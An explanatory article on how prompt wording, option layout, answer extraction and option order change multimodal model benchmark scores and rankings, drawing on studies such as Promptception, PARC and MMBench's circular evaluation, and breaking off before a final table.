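# Prompt sensitivity and fair comparison in the evaluation of multimodal large language models

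## How a prompt becomes part of a benchmark score

A multimodal large language model (multimodal model) takes images or video as well as text and replies in text. Developers and outside researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Each item in a benchmark consists of a question, its image or video, any answer options, and the correct answer. The evaluator sends the items to a model, marks the replies and reports the share that are correct.

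Benchmarks store their items as data, so before a model can answer an item, someone has to write it out and decide whether to label the options with letters or numbers, where to break lines and what instruction to include. The prompt is all the text sent to the model with the image. The prompt template is the fixed wording and layout into which each item's question and options are inserted. Two evaluators can run the same model on the same benchmark with different templates and get different scores, and the gap is sometimes large enough to change which model ranks first. Prompt sensitivity is the extent to which a model's answers or score change when the prompt changes but the task does not.

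Seven benchmarks come up repeatedly in research on the subject:

- MMMU: Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *MMMU*, collected about 11,500 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, most of them multiple-choice.
- MMMU-Pro: Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, made a harder version by removing questions that text-only models could answer, offering up to ten options and adding a setting in which the whole question sits inside a screenshot or photo.
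- MMStar has 1,500 multiple-choice questions, chosen so that answering them requires the image.
- MMBench covers a broad range of perception and reasoning skills, and its scoring scheme repeats each question with the options rotated.
- MVBench has 4,000 questions about video, in 20 tasks that no single frame can settle.
- MMT-Bench spreads multiple-choice questions over a very wide range of visual tasks, including driving and navigation.
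- A-OKVQA has questions about everyday pictures that also call for general knowledge.

### From image and text to a reply

Most multimodal models have three components (Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025, *Unexplored Flaws in Multiple-Choice VQA Evaluations*). A vision encoder turns the image into a series of numerical features, called visual tokens. A projector, usually a small neural network, maps those tokens into the space in which the language model represents text. The language model then receives the text tokens (words or pieces of words) and the projected visual tokens as one sequence. It generates its reply one token at a time, with each new token depending on the whole input and the reply so far. The reply ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

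In this design the encoder processes only the image, so rewording the question changes the text tokens but not the visual tokens. Replacing a full stop with a bracket gives the language model a different input, and every token of the reply depends on that input, so the answer may or may not change. People ignore the bracket because they learn early on that it carries no information, but a model must have learned this in training.

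The length limit is set separately from the prompt, but it affects which prompts can work. Rosenthal and colleagues allow only as many tokens as the longest option label needs, so a model asked to reason step by step would run out of tokens before reaching an answer.

### One item, written out

Take an invented item. The dataset record holds a photograph of a street, a question ("What is the man at the bus stop holding?"), a list of four options (an umbrella, a newspaper, a suitcase, a guitar case) and a note that the second option is correct. A simple template turns the record into this prompt, which will be called p1:

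```
What is the man at the bus stop holding?
A. An umbrella
B. A newspaper
C. A suitcase
D. A guitar case
Answer with the option letter from the given choices directly.
```

The instruction on the last line comes from the baseline prompt in *Promptception* (Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan, 2025), a study of prompt wording. The parts of the prompt and some of the evaluator's other choices are as follows.

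| Part | In p1 | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The first line | The same line after the word "Question:" |
| Option labels | A, B, C, D | a, b, c, d; 1, 2, 3, 4; I, II, III, IV |
| Delimiter (between a label and its option) | Full stop | Colon; closing bracket; a pair of brackets |
| Separator (between one option and the next) | Line break | Comma; semicolon |
| Instruction | The last line | Other wording, or a place before the question |
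| System message | None | A standing instruction, such as a role for the model |
| Chat template | Set by the model's developer | Differs between model families |

The last two rows, the system message and the chat template, don't appear in the text above. A system message is text placed before the user's question that applies to the whole conversation, such as a sentence describing the model as a careful assistant. A chat template is the set of markers that show where the system message ends, the user's turn begins, the image belongs and the reply should start. Developers train conversational models on text with such markers, and each family of models has its own. With an openly released model, the evaluator's software adds the markers. With a model behind a company's interface, the company adds them where the evaluator can't see them, and may add other text too. So two models can receive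 the same p1 from the evaluator and still process different sequences of text tokens.

Now the same item in two more prompts. In p2 the options follow the layout that Rosenthal and colleagues list as standard for A-OKVQA, with lowercase labels in double brackets:

```
What is the man at the bus stop holding?
(a) An umbrella
(b) A newspaper
(c) A suitcase
(d) A guitar case
Reply with the letter of the correct option only.
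```

In p3 the options follow the layout they list for MMBench, with semicolons between them, and the instruction moves to the top:

```
Choose the correct option and give only its letter.
Question: What is the man at the bus stop holding?
Options: A. An umbrella; B. A newspaper; C. A suitcase; D. A guitar case
```

A person taking a test would treat all three as the same question and probably wouldn't notice the differences. The four label styles, four delimiters and three separators in the table combine into 48 layouts. The four options can also appear in 24 orders, which makes 1,152 versions of the bus-stop item, all with the same wording in the question and instruction.

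### From reply to mark

Suppose the model replies to p1 with the single letter B. The evaluator compares the reply with the correct label, which is also B, and marks the item correct. Under p2 the correct label is b, so the answer key has to change with the template.

Replies are often less tidy. The model might write "B.", or "The man is holding a newspaper", or a paragraph of reasoning with the answer at the end. Answer extraction turns such a reply into an answer that can be marked, and evaluators do it differently. Rosenthal and colleagues skip this step and accept only an exact match with the label, so "B." counts as wrong. They instruct the model not to add a bracket, colon or dot. For MMMU, Yue and colleagues wrote rules that search a long reply for numbers and concluding phrases. Ismithdeen and colleagues first use a pattern-matching program to look for an option letter. If it finds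 none, a second language model (GPT-4o mini) tries to infer which option the reply meant.

Two figures then summarise the run. Accuracy is the number of items marked correct divided by the number of items. Coverage is the share of replies that contain a valid option label, whether or not it is the right one. Say a benchmark has 200 items with four options each. The model gives a valid label on 190 of them, and on 152 of those the label is correct. Then:

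coverage = 190 / 200 = 95%

accuracy = 152 / 200 = 76%

Among the valid replies, the model was right on 152 of 190, or 80%. Accuracy here is coverage multiplied by that 80%, so a prompt can lower accuracy by making the model choose wrong options more often or by making it fail more often to name an option.

The evaluator also needs a rule for scoring the ten replies without a label. Counting them as wrong gives the 76% above. In MMMU, Yue and colleagues substitute a random option when a multiple-choice reply has no valid answer, which on four-option items would add 2.5 correct answers on average and bring the score to about 77%. Ismithdeen and colleagues count unresolved replies as wrong, except that they drop an item from the calculation if GPT-4o declined to answer it for safety reasons. If all ten replies were refusals of that kind, the score would be 152 out of 190, or 80%. Each rule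 is defensible, but they can give different scores for the same replies, so when models are scored under different rules, the gap between their scores partly reflects the rules.

### Which changes leave the task the same

The three prompts above differ by meaning-preserving variation, a change of wording or layout that leaves the task and the correct answer the same. Other changes look just as small but alter what the model has to do. *Promptception* lists several. One prompt states that option A has a 25% chance of being correct. Another claims that C was the answer to 70% of similar questions in the past. A third adds options such as "Not sure", so that the model can decline to answer. A fourth has the model act as a careless student who overlooks details and makes frequent mistakes.

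One way to sort such cases is to imagine a competent, cooperative person who receives both versions. If that person would have a reason to answer differently, the task has changed. Switching between p1 and p2 gives no such reason. The careless-student prompt does, because a person who follows it will sometimes choose an option other than the newspaper, which is still recorded as correct. A model whose accuracy falls under that prompt may be following instructions well, and it would be a mistake to call it fragile.

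Ismithdeen and colleagues note that an ideal model's scores could vary a good deal across their 61 prompt types just because it does what each one asks, so they also analyse the prompts in three groups, which they call positive, neutral and negative. That helps, but the groups are based on how a prompt is framed, not on whether it changes the task. The negative group includes misspelled instructions and questions in capitals, which don't change the task, along with the false hints and the careless student, which do. The range of scores over that group, or over the whole set, therefore combines the effects of rewording a task with the effects of changing it.

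Evaluators can rule out hints when they design their prompts. *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models criticise flawed inputs without being asked, uses three versions of its prompt: the original, one in a formal academic style and one cut down to a minimal instruction. None of the three may contain language that hints at errors. The task is to notice that something is wrong, so even a natural-sounding phrase like "check for mistakes" would give part of it away.

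Whether a change preserves meaning can also depend on the item. Numbering the options 1 to 4 doesn't change the meaning of the bus-stop question. But if the question were how many people are waiting, and the options were 2, 3, 4 and 5, a reply of "3" could mean the third option or three people. Similarly, shuffling images is harmless unless a question mentions "the second image". In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) tested whether the order of images affects answers, and screened out every item whose question or options referred to an image's position. This removed 52 of 70 items from one dataset but only 5 of 200 from another, a difference that would have been hard to predict without reading the items.

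Instructions to reason step by step are harder to classify. They preserve meaning under the definition, because the question and the correct answer stay the same. But they also require different work from the model and give it room to do that work. It seems cleaner to separate them from plain rewordings and treat them as elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings so that a model shows what it can do.

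### The score as A(m, p)

A score therefore belongs to a model and a prompt together. Write A(m, p) for the accuracy of model m under prompt p, with the items, the settings and the marking rules held fixed. Here p stands for the whole template and not for the text of any single item. For a benchmark of n items,

A(m, p) = (number of items on which m, given p, is marked correct) / n

A leaderboard normally reports one number per model, which is A(m, p) for one value of p. Standard benchmarks also score each item with its options in a single order, as Paruchuri and colleagues point out. The value of p can differ between models on the same leaderboard. For the original MMMU results, Yue and colleagues used the prompt that came with each model. If a model had none for the type of question, they tried out prompts on the validation items and kept the most effective. For MMMU-Pro, Yue and colleagues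 ran each model with a direct prompt and with one that called for step-by-step reasoning, then put the higher of A(m, direct) and A(m, reasoning) in the main results. The better prompt may differ between models.

A ranking reversal occurs when one model scores higher under one prompt and the other scores higher under another. For models X and Y and prompts p1 and p2, that means:

A(X, p1) > A(Y, p1), but A(X, p2) < A(Y, p2)

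Prompt sensitivity on its own does not produce a reversal, as some invented scores show.

| | p1 | p2 | p3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 78% | 71% | 70% |
| Model Y | 74% | 75% | 66% |

Both models lose eight points when the prompt changes from p1 to p3, so both are sensitive to the change, but X stays four points ahead. From p1 to p2, X loses seven points while Y gains one, and X falls from four points ahead to four behind. The order can flip only when the difference between the two models' score changes is larger than the lead, and here it is eight points against four. Two models half a point apart can swap places if they respond slightly differently to a change as small as a semicolon, while a gap of twenty points would need a large difference. Measuring one model's sensitivity therefore can't show whether its place in a ranking is safe, because that also depends on the other model's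 scores under the same prompts.

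## Testing how wording and instructions change scores

To test whether one model still outscores another when the prompt is reworded, an evaluator has to run both under several prompts. These runs are simple to set up, but their results are easy to misread because a new prompt usually differs from the old one in several ways at once.

### Building a wording test

A wording test starts from a baseline prompt, such as p1 for the bus-stop item, and adds copies that each differ from it in one feature. The images, the order of the options, the length limit and the marking rules stay the same, and every model gets every copy. A small set might look like this:

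| Prompt | What differs from p1 | New text |
|---|---|---|
| w0 | Nothing | None |
| w1 | Wording of the question | What object is the man at the bus stop holding? |
| w2 | Wording of the instruction | Reply with the letter of the correct option only. |
| w3 | Place of the instruction | Same instruction, above the question |
| w4 | Form of the reply | End your reply with "Answer:" and the letter of the correct option. |

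Prompt w0 repeats p1 to show how much a score varies when the prompt stays the same. Ismithdeen and colleagues ran their open models (whose weights anyone can download) three times on MMStar and found a standard deviation below 0.3 points, so a two-point shift there is more than run-to-run noise. Prompt w4 changes the answer format and also lets the model write something before its answer, which p1 discourages. To test format alone, the evaluator would need another version of the prompt that asks only for "Answer:" and the letter.

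Someone then has to check that each rewording keeps the question's meaning, especially if a model wrote it. *PARC* (Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used the language model Llama 3 70B to shorten questions. One example in the instructions given to Llama shortens "Which cloud is whiter?" to "Which cloud?", which nobody could answer. A simple safeguard is to have two people answer a sample of the reworded items without seeing the original wording.

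The baseline needs the same attention. One MMBench question mentioned that a dog was jumping and playing Frisbee, which ruled out two of the four options even without the image. Schmalfuss and colleagues shortened it to ask only what the dog does. If a rewording removes such a clue but the baseline keeps it, the score will fall for a reason unrelated to prompt sensitivity.

Simple questions make the results easier to interpret. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) uses about 19,000 questions about traffic scenes, such as whether a pedestrian is present or which way one is walking. It tests how equivalent rewordings affect models with fewer than four billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a car's hardware. The questions need no reasoning, so a change in score can't come from a prompt that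 encourages it. The possible answers are also equally common at each distance, so a wording that only makes a model answer "left" more often doesn't raise its overall score. The models' accuracy is already low, with the best averaging about 60%, compared with about 85% for a small group of people.

### Sixty-one prompts on ten models

Ismithdeen and colleagues ran a much larger test. Their 61 prompts fall into 15 categories:

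- Layout and language: option labels, structured formats such as JSON, the position of the instruction, spelling and grammar, and length.
- Reasoning and context: step-by-step reasoning, hints and uncertainty, target audience, role play, and warnings about bias.
- Task and motivation: what to focus on, the form of the answer, penalties, rewards, and competition.

Two of the prompts apply only to video, so the image benchmarks use the other 59. Eight of the ten models are open: LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B, MiniCPM-V 2.6, Llama 3.2 11B Vision, Molmo-7B and three sizes of InternVL2.5 (1, 8 and 38 billion parameters). The other two, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are proprietary, so outsiders can use them only through a company's interface. All ten date from 2024 and have newer successors. The benchmarks are MMStar, MMMU-Pro and MVBench, though Llama and Molmo ran only on MMStar.

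To summarise a model's scores on a benchmark, Ismithdeen and colleagues use a trimmed mean. They sort the scores X from lowest to highest, drop the top and bottom tenth and average the rest. For N prompts:

k = round(0.10 × N)

trimmed mean = (X(k+1) + … + X(N−k)) / (N − 2k)

With 59 prompts, k is 6 and the mean covers the middle 47. Their other measure, percentage relative accuracy, is 100 times the score under a prompt divided by the baseline score. It puts models of different strength on one scale, so each prompt's effect can be averaged over models. For open models, they leave out any value below 80 because they consider such collapses peculiar to one model. This makes the average easier to read, but it omits collapses that anyone planning an evaluation would want to know about.

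### Which change caused the reversal

Gemini 1.5 Pro leads GPT-4o on four-option MMMU-Pro by 58.3% to 53.5% with the baseline prompt, but trails by 57.0% to 57.8% on the trimmed mean across prompts. With 1,730 items, each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the second gap is too small to show that GPT-4o is better. However, Gemini's lead of nearly five points disappears when the trimmed mean is used.

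| Instruction | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer with the letter directly (baseline) | 53.5 | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Respond only with the letter | 52.7 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| Answer in the form "Answer: LETTER" | 61.3 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| Make the last line "Answer: LETTER" | 66.2 | 65.8 | 57.7 |

Asking for "Answer:" before the letter raises GPT-4o's score by 7.8 points and lowers Gemini's by 0.4, which puts GPT-4o ahead of Gemini. The last instruction allows any text before the final line, and both proprietary models score much higher with it. InternVL2.5-38B has the highest baseline score of the three but is eight points behind both of the others with this instruction.

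GPT-4o scores 66.2% with the last-line instruction alone and 66.5% when it is also told to think step by step, so it seems to reason before answering without being told to. The headline figure in *Promptception*, accuracy shifts of up to 15%, also comes from these answer-format prompts. The largest gap between two of them in the published scores is 14.5 points, for Gemini 1.5 Pro on the ten-option version of MMMU-Pro.

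Plain rewording changed the ranking much less. Eleven of the prompts, including the baseline, ask for the letter directly and vary only the labels, headings, position, spelling, capitals or grammar. Gemini 1.5 Pro led GPT-4o on all eleven, by 0.1 to 5.5 points.

### Are proprietary models more sensitive?

Ismithdeen and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are more sensitive to phrasing than open ones, perhaps because their developers train them harder to follow instructions. They calculated the standard deviation of each model's scores within each category of prompts, and counted anything above 0.78 points as high. Both proprietary models exceeded this threshold in all 15 categories. There were only six categories in which most open models exceeded it.

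The table gives each model's range, which is its highest published score minus its lowest, over different subsets of the prompts.

| Model | MMStar, all 59 prompts | MMStar, without the careless student | MMStar, 11 rewordings | MMMU-Pro, 11 rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 43.0 | 12.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | 36.5 | 17.7 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| InternVL2.5-1B | 22.6 | 22.6 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
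| Molmo-7B | 22.6 | 22.6 | 3.4 | – |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 15.2 | 15.2 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 10.1 | 10.1 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 7.4 | 7.4 | 2.6 | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Across all the prompts, the two proprietary models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, have by far the largest score ranges. Much of this variation comes from the careless-student prompt, and without it, two open models vary more than either of them. On the eleven rewordings, the proprietary models' ranges fall among those of the open models on MMStar and are slightly larger on MMMU-Pro. I would therefore describe the result differently from the study. The proprietary models' scores change more in response to instructions about what to do, but there is little sign that they are more sensitive to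 phrasing.

The two groups also received different prompts. Where an open model read that it should respond only with the letter, a proprietary model often read that the last line of its reply should contain the letter. The proprietary models could therefore reason under some prompts and not others, which widens their range. For open models the step-by-step prompts told them to think and also to write only the letter, so the finding that reasoning doesn't help them is weaker than it looks. (They did no better under the last-line instruction, which everyone received in the same words.)

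Using two models, from two companies, to represent all proprietary models is a bigger concern than sample size. Ismithdeen and colleagues tested both models on all of MMStar and MMMU-Pro. Cost limited them to 100 videos only on MVBench, where each video counts for one percentage point and the standard error is about five points. They leave those results out when they compare categories for these models. They also reran six open models on the same 100 videos, and the trimmed means stayed within about 2.4 points of the full results.

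The scores of InternVL2.5-1B and Molmo-7B vary widely for a different reason. InternVL2.5-1B sometimes copied the placeholder for the letter instead of filling it in. Molmo-7B lost about 20 points under a prompt that ended in "(A/A/A/A)", because it tended to repeat that string. An evaluator should separate these failures to answer from wrong choices before drawing conclusions about what a model can see.

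### When a lower score means obedience

On MMStar, the careless-student prompt lowers GPT-4o's accuracy from 53.5% to 28.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 51.5% to 20.1%. Averaged over the benchmarks, the two models lose about half their baseline accuracy. Gemini's MMStar score is below the 25% expected from random guessing. Unless many of its replies named no option, it must have been identifying right answers and avoiding them. Doing so fits the assigned role fairly well and takes more understanding of the picture than guessing does.

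LLaVA-OneVision-7B scores 60.1% under the same prompt, against 61.5% on the baseline. This small difference could appeal to someone looking for a robust model, but it also means that a clear instruction had little effect on the score. A model that is unaffected by bad instructions may be unaffected by good ones too. Scores can vary little either because the model recognizes that two prompts mean the same thing or because neither prompt has much influence on its answers.

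An evaluator can separate instruction-following from sensitivity to wording by checking, before the run, whether each prompt would give a cooperative person a reason to answer differently. Any prompt that would do so belongs in a separate test of instruction-following. Ismithdeen and colleagues find the same pattern of sensitivity in their positive, neutral and negative prompt groups. But the groups still mix prompts that call for different forms of answer, so they don't isolate the effect of giving the model room to reason.

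### What survives of the prompting advice

Ismithdeen and colleagues turn their results into advice. For open models they recommend:

- short, direct instructions
- option letters in brackets
- headings for the question and the options
- the question and options at the end
- no JSON or similar formats, and no personas or rewards

They recommend giving proprietary models room to reason rather than asking them for only an answer letter. They also say that penalties, rewards and warnings about bias improve accuracy, while competitive language lowers it.

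The advice about penalties illustrates the problem with changing two things in one prompt. The four penalty prompts threaten the model with lost points or credibility, and they also specify the answer format "Answer: LETTER". On MMStar, GPT-4o averages 58.7% with these prompts, 5.2 points above the baseline, but a plain prompt with the same format and no threat gets 57.8%. On MMMU-Pro, the penalty prompts average 60.4% and the plain prompt gets 61.3%. Compared with the plain prompt, the threats raise the score by 0.9 points on MMStar and lower it by 0.9 on MMMU-Pro. The answer format helps GPT-4o, while the threats make no consistent difference. Warnings about bias look similar. One of them scores 57.3% on MMStar and 60.7% on MMMU-Pro, slightly below the plain prompt on both.

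The recommendation to leave room for reasoning has much better support than the layout advice for open models. Leaving room for reasoning raises scores by roughly 10 points for both proprietary models on both image benchmarks. The layout advice rests on averages of small effects. For example, adding a "Question:" heading raises Qwen2-VL-7B's score from 56.0% to 59.4% on MMStar but leaves it at 45.8% on MMMU-Pro.

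### Rewording a question and reversing it

The prompts in *Promptception* mostly leave the question unchanged, whereas Schmalfuss and colleagues rewrite it and also alter the images. They tested 22 open models from seven families on MMBench and on six datasets of questions about which of two pictures has more of some quality. Some of their 11 variations, such as a wordier question or a blurred image, keep the correct answer the same. Others reverse it, for instance by asking which animal has shorter fur instead of longer.

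Reversing a question changes the odds of a lucky guess. Of three objects, one may be red, but then two are not red, and either would be a correct answer to the negated question. PARC therefore calibrates each score s against the score r that random guessing would give:

calibrated score = (s − r) / (1 − r) if s is at least r

calibrated score = (s − r) / r if s is below r

Random guessing scores 0 on this scale and a perfect model scores 1. Suppose a model gets 70% on the original questions, where chance is 1/3, and 80% on the negated ones, where chance is 2/3. Its calibrated scores are (0.70 − 1/3) / (2/3) = 0.55 and (0.80 − 2/3) / (1/3) = 0.40, so it does worse on the negated questions despite its higher raw accuracy.

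Schmalfuss and colleagues also define a reliability score, which combines accuracy with certainty. They take the probabilities that a model gives to the n options and use conformal prediction, a statistical method that picks out a set of likely answers, tuned to contain a correct one at least 90% of the time. If the set has c members:

certainty = 1 − (c − 1) / (n − 1)

reliability = (2 × accuracy − 1) × certainty

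The result runs from −1 for a model that is confidently wrong to 1 for one that is confidently right. Where guessing gives an accuracy r other than 50%, raising accuracy to the power log 2 / log(1/r) puts the zero point back at chance. With two options, a reliability of 0.3 means that certainty and calibrated accuracy are both at least 0.3. With more options, the bound on accuracy is only approximate.

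The table shows averages over the models and datasets. Consistency is the calibrated share of items on which the answer stays the same after a rewording, or changes after a reversal.

| Variation | Correct answer | Accuracy | Consistency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.49 | – | 0.29 |
| Question turned into an instruction | Same | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Shorter question | Same | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
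| Wordier question | Same | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Image blurred | Same | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.26 |
| Image brightened | Same | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.21 |
| Image rotated | Same | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| "Not" added | Reversed | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| "More" changed to "less" | Reversed | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Antonym used | Reversed | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Two images swapped | Reversed | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
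| One image exchanged | Reversed | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

Antonyms and exchanged images lowered scores the most, but they alter the question, so they test whether a model understands opposites and comparisons. The first three variations matter most to an evaluator worried about wording. The wordier question lowers calibrated accuracy by 0.07, which is 3.5 percentage points on a two-option dataset. A consistency of 0.63 on such a dataset would mean that nearly one answer in five changed. Most of the changes cancelled out, so much of the instability can't be seen from accuracy alone.

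InternVL2-40B has the best average reliability (0.40) and consistency (0.71). Larger models in a family generally do better, but family matters more than size. InternVL2-2B, for example, is about level with LLaVA-1.5 13B. Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect that large, carefully selected training sets explain the difference, although the families differ in other ways too. Their ranking also partly reflects accuracy, because a weak model that gave the same answers under every rewording would still get a low reliability score. They could not include proprietary models because the method needs the probabilities behind each answer.

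### Newer models and other tasks

Tests from 2026 suggest that ordinary rewording still has small average effects, with exceptions. *MMPCBench* reports that scores shifted by at most 2.9 points when it ran 300 items under its three prompt versions. On the full benchmark, models point out the flaw in an input 33% of the time on average. A rate like that, measured on 300 items, has a standard error of:

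√(0.33 × 0.67 / 300) = 2.7 points

Using the same items in all three versions makes the estimated differences between their scores more precise than separate samples would. Even so, if 30 of the 300 outcomes changed from one version to another, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 points, so a shift of 2.9 points could easily be noise. The check could also have missed a real effect of three points, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

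*EPIC-Bench* (Shan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) asks models to locate objects and regions in scenes that a robot might face, and compares their output with outlines drawn by people. Changing the prompt barely changed the average score across models, but that average hid one model's drop from 35.75 to 24.41 under a simple reasoning prompt. The drop is about as large as the gap between Gemini 3 Pro (54.81) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (43.24) in the main results. It may have happened because the model repeated itself until it reached the length limit, which Shan and colleagues found smaller reasoning models can do.

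In a simulated grasping test from the same study, Shan and colleagues replaced simple names like "cookie box" with harder descriptions like "the red object pointed to by the scissors" for the same targets. Gemini 3 found the target in 80% of trials with the simple names and 45.5% with the descriptions, and GPT-5.2 fell from 36% to 14%. I wouldn't count this as prompt sensitivity, because the model also has to find the scissors and work out where they point, which is extra work for a person too.

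By far the largest effects come from robot control, where vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, tested two such models in simulation. π0.5 succeeded in 100% of 50 runs with the instruction "fire up the stove" and 6% of 50 runs with "turn on the stove". π0 had already been trained on rephrased instructions, but its success rate on one task still fell from 69% to 8% when the instruction no longer described the eggplant as purple.

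Watts and Cui searched for these extreme cases. They used a language model to propose sets of phrases that differed by one edit, and kept the sets with a statistically significant gap. They tested 426 pairs for π0.5 without correcting for the number of tests, so they estimate that about 21 would pass by chance. Some of the smaller gaps could therefore be due to chance, though 50 successes against 3 could not.

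The frequency of large gaps is more useful for planning. On tasks from the data used to fine-tune π0.5, 44% of the pairs differed significantly and by at least 18 points, compared with only 5% on other tasks. Convoluted instructions cut success from 97% to 47% on the familiar tasks but made no measurable difference on the unfamiliar ones (52% and 48%). Watts and Cui suggest that the model responds to language only where it was trained to. If so, its stability on unfamiliar tasks is no more reassuring than LLaVA-OneVision's stability under the careless-student prompt.

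Wording can also distort comparisons between tasks. With standard instructions, π0 scored 21 points higher on tasks whose nouns appeared in its training data than on tasks with new nouns. When Watts and Cui searched for the best phrase for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. Much of π0's apparent difficulty with new objects therefore came from the words used for them.

### What size of effect to expect

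These figures are rough guides for planning, and the first two rows rest mainly on models from 2024.

| Model and change | Effect to plan for |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model, with the same task and form of reply but different wording or layout | 1 to 5 points between the best and worst of about ten prompts |
| Model that can reason in its reply, with an instruction that allows or prevents it | About 10 to 15 points, usually a gain from reasoning but sometimes a loss |
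| Very small model, or one that is poor at following reply formats | 20 points or more if it stops naming an option |
| Robot-control model on tasks from its fine-tuning data | Tens of points from a single word, occasionally over 90 |

Rewording the prompt could plausibly change which of two general-purpose models scores higher if they are less than about five points apart. Across the eleven rewordings on MMMU-Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro's lead over GPT-4o varied by 5.4 points, although neither model's own score varied by more than 4.8. Rewording is unlikely to reverse a ten-point lead, but an instruction that lets one model reason and stops the other from doing so could.

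The result in the second row is the most likely to change. Many recent models reason before their visible reply begins, so an instruction to answer directly may lower their scores less than it lowered GPT-4o's. A developer's default settings can also limit that hidden reasoning, which would lower scores in the same way through a setting that isn't in the prompt.

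## Testing option labels, punctuation and the order of inputs

A layout test changes only the labels and punctuation around the options, without rewording the question or instruction. An order test changes only the order of the options, passages or images. Either change can affect a model's score more than rewording does.

### Crossing the features

Changing one feature of the bus-stop item's layout at a time requires nine prompts: the baseline, three other label styles, three other delimiters and two other separators. Testing every combination of label style, delimiter and separator requires 48.

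The extra runs are there to catch combinations. Rosenthal and colleagues publish scores for all 48 formats, including these four for LLaVA-OneVision-7B on A-OKVQA, all with line breaks between the options:

| | Full stop | Double brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Uppercase labels | 91.1% | 90.7% |
| Lowercase labels | 90.8% | 42.4% |

When option labels are uppercase with a full stop, switching to lowercase lowers the score by 0.3 points, and so does switching to double brackets. Someone who tested one change at a time would conclude that neither matters. But making both changes together lowers the score by nearly 49 points and produces the standard format for A-OKVQA.

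### Rotating the options

Option position can distort a layout test. If a new label style makes a model favour the first option, its score will rise or fall depending on how often the right answer comes first. *MMBench* (2023) introduced the usual safeguard, circular evaluation. The evaluator asks each question as many times as it has options. Between rounds, every option moves up one place and the first goes to the end. In the bus-stop item, the newspaper moves from B to A, then to D, then to C.

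Evaluators mark the rotations in two ways. Under MMBench's strict rule, a model gets credit for a question only if it answers every rotation correctly. Rosenthal and colleagues count each rotation as a separate question, which amounts to averaging. For a four-option question the two rules treat some simple cases very differently:

| Model's behaviour | Averaged score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
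| Always replies B | 25% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 0.4% |
| Has a 90% chance of being right in each rotation, independently | 90% | 66% |

The strict rule takes less computation than it seems to, because the evaluator can stop at the first wrong reply. It also brings the expected score from guessing close to zero. But it penalises every kind of inconsistency, including uncertainty, so a large drop under the strict rule doesn't show that a model prefers certain positions. *Evaluating Visual and Cultural Interpretation* (2024) infers such a preference from relative drops of 17% to 30%. A better check is to count how often the model picks each position over all the rotations. Rosenthal and colleagues did this and found nearly even choices on four of their five datasets, with exceptions such as LLaVA-OneVision under Roman numerals.

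*Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025) reports scores for the small model GPT-5-nano that show how much the rules can differ in practice.

| Benchmark | One order | Average over rotations | Every rotation right |
|---|---|---|---|
| SITE | 71.0% | 61.5% | 48.0% |
| MMSI | 31.3% | 29.2% | 9.8% |
| CoreCognition | 72.3% | 72.4% | 66.8% |

The averaged score counts a question with six options six times and a question with two options twice, so it gives more weight to questions with many options. This can push it above or below the one-order score even if position has no effect. Averaging within each question first would give every question equal weight. The same study found that models ranked broadly the same with one option order as under the strict rule, and concluded that one order is enough for a fair comparison. That is reasonable for models whose scores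 are far apart, but a broadly similar ranking is weak evidence that one order is enough to compare two models a point apart.

Circular evaluation remains in use. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, applies the strict rule. It uses rotations instead of every possible order because they require fewer runs, four rather than 24 for a question with four options. However, rotation mostly keeps the same options next to each other, so the newspaper always follows the umbrella, except when the umbrella is last.

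### Seven models under 48 formats

Rosenthal and colleagues combined rotation with the full cross of formats. Their seven models are Gemma-3 (4B), LLaVA-1.5 (7B), LLaVA-OneVision (7B), Phi-3.5 and Phi-4 (3.8B each), Qwen2-VL (7B) and Qwen2.5-VL (7B), which date from 2023 to 2025. Besides A-OKVQA and MMBench, the datasets are HRBench-4K and V\*Bench, which use high-resolution images, and MME-RealWorld-Lite, which covers several domains and has five options per question. Rotation turns the five datasets into 20,447 questions, so the whole study comprises:

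20,447 questions × 48 formats × 7 models = 6,870,192 evaluations

The researchers put the computing time at about 2,260 hours and describe the design as a reference rather than a protocol for others to follow. They turned off random sampling, so an open model always gives the same reply to the same input.

The rankings were steadiest on HRBench-4K, where Qwen2.5-VL came first in 47 of the 48 formats. It came first in all 48 on MMBench, but its lead shrank to 0.1 points in one format, and the models below it changed places. On A-OKVQA and MME-RealWorld-Lite, no model kept a stable rank, and three models took first place on each benchmark, depending on the format.

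The format affects some models much more than others. The table below shows their scores on A-OKVQA, and its last column includes only the formats in which a model's coverage was at least 99%.

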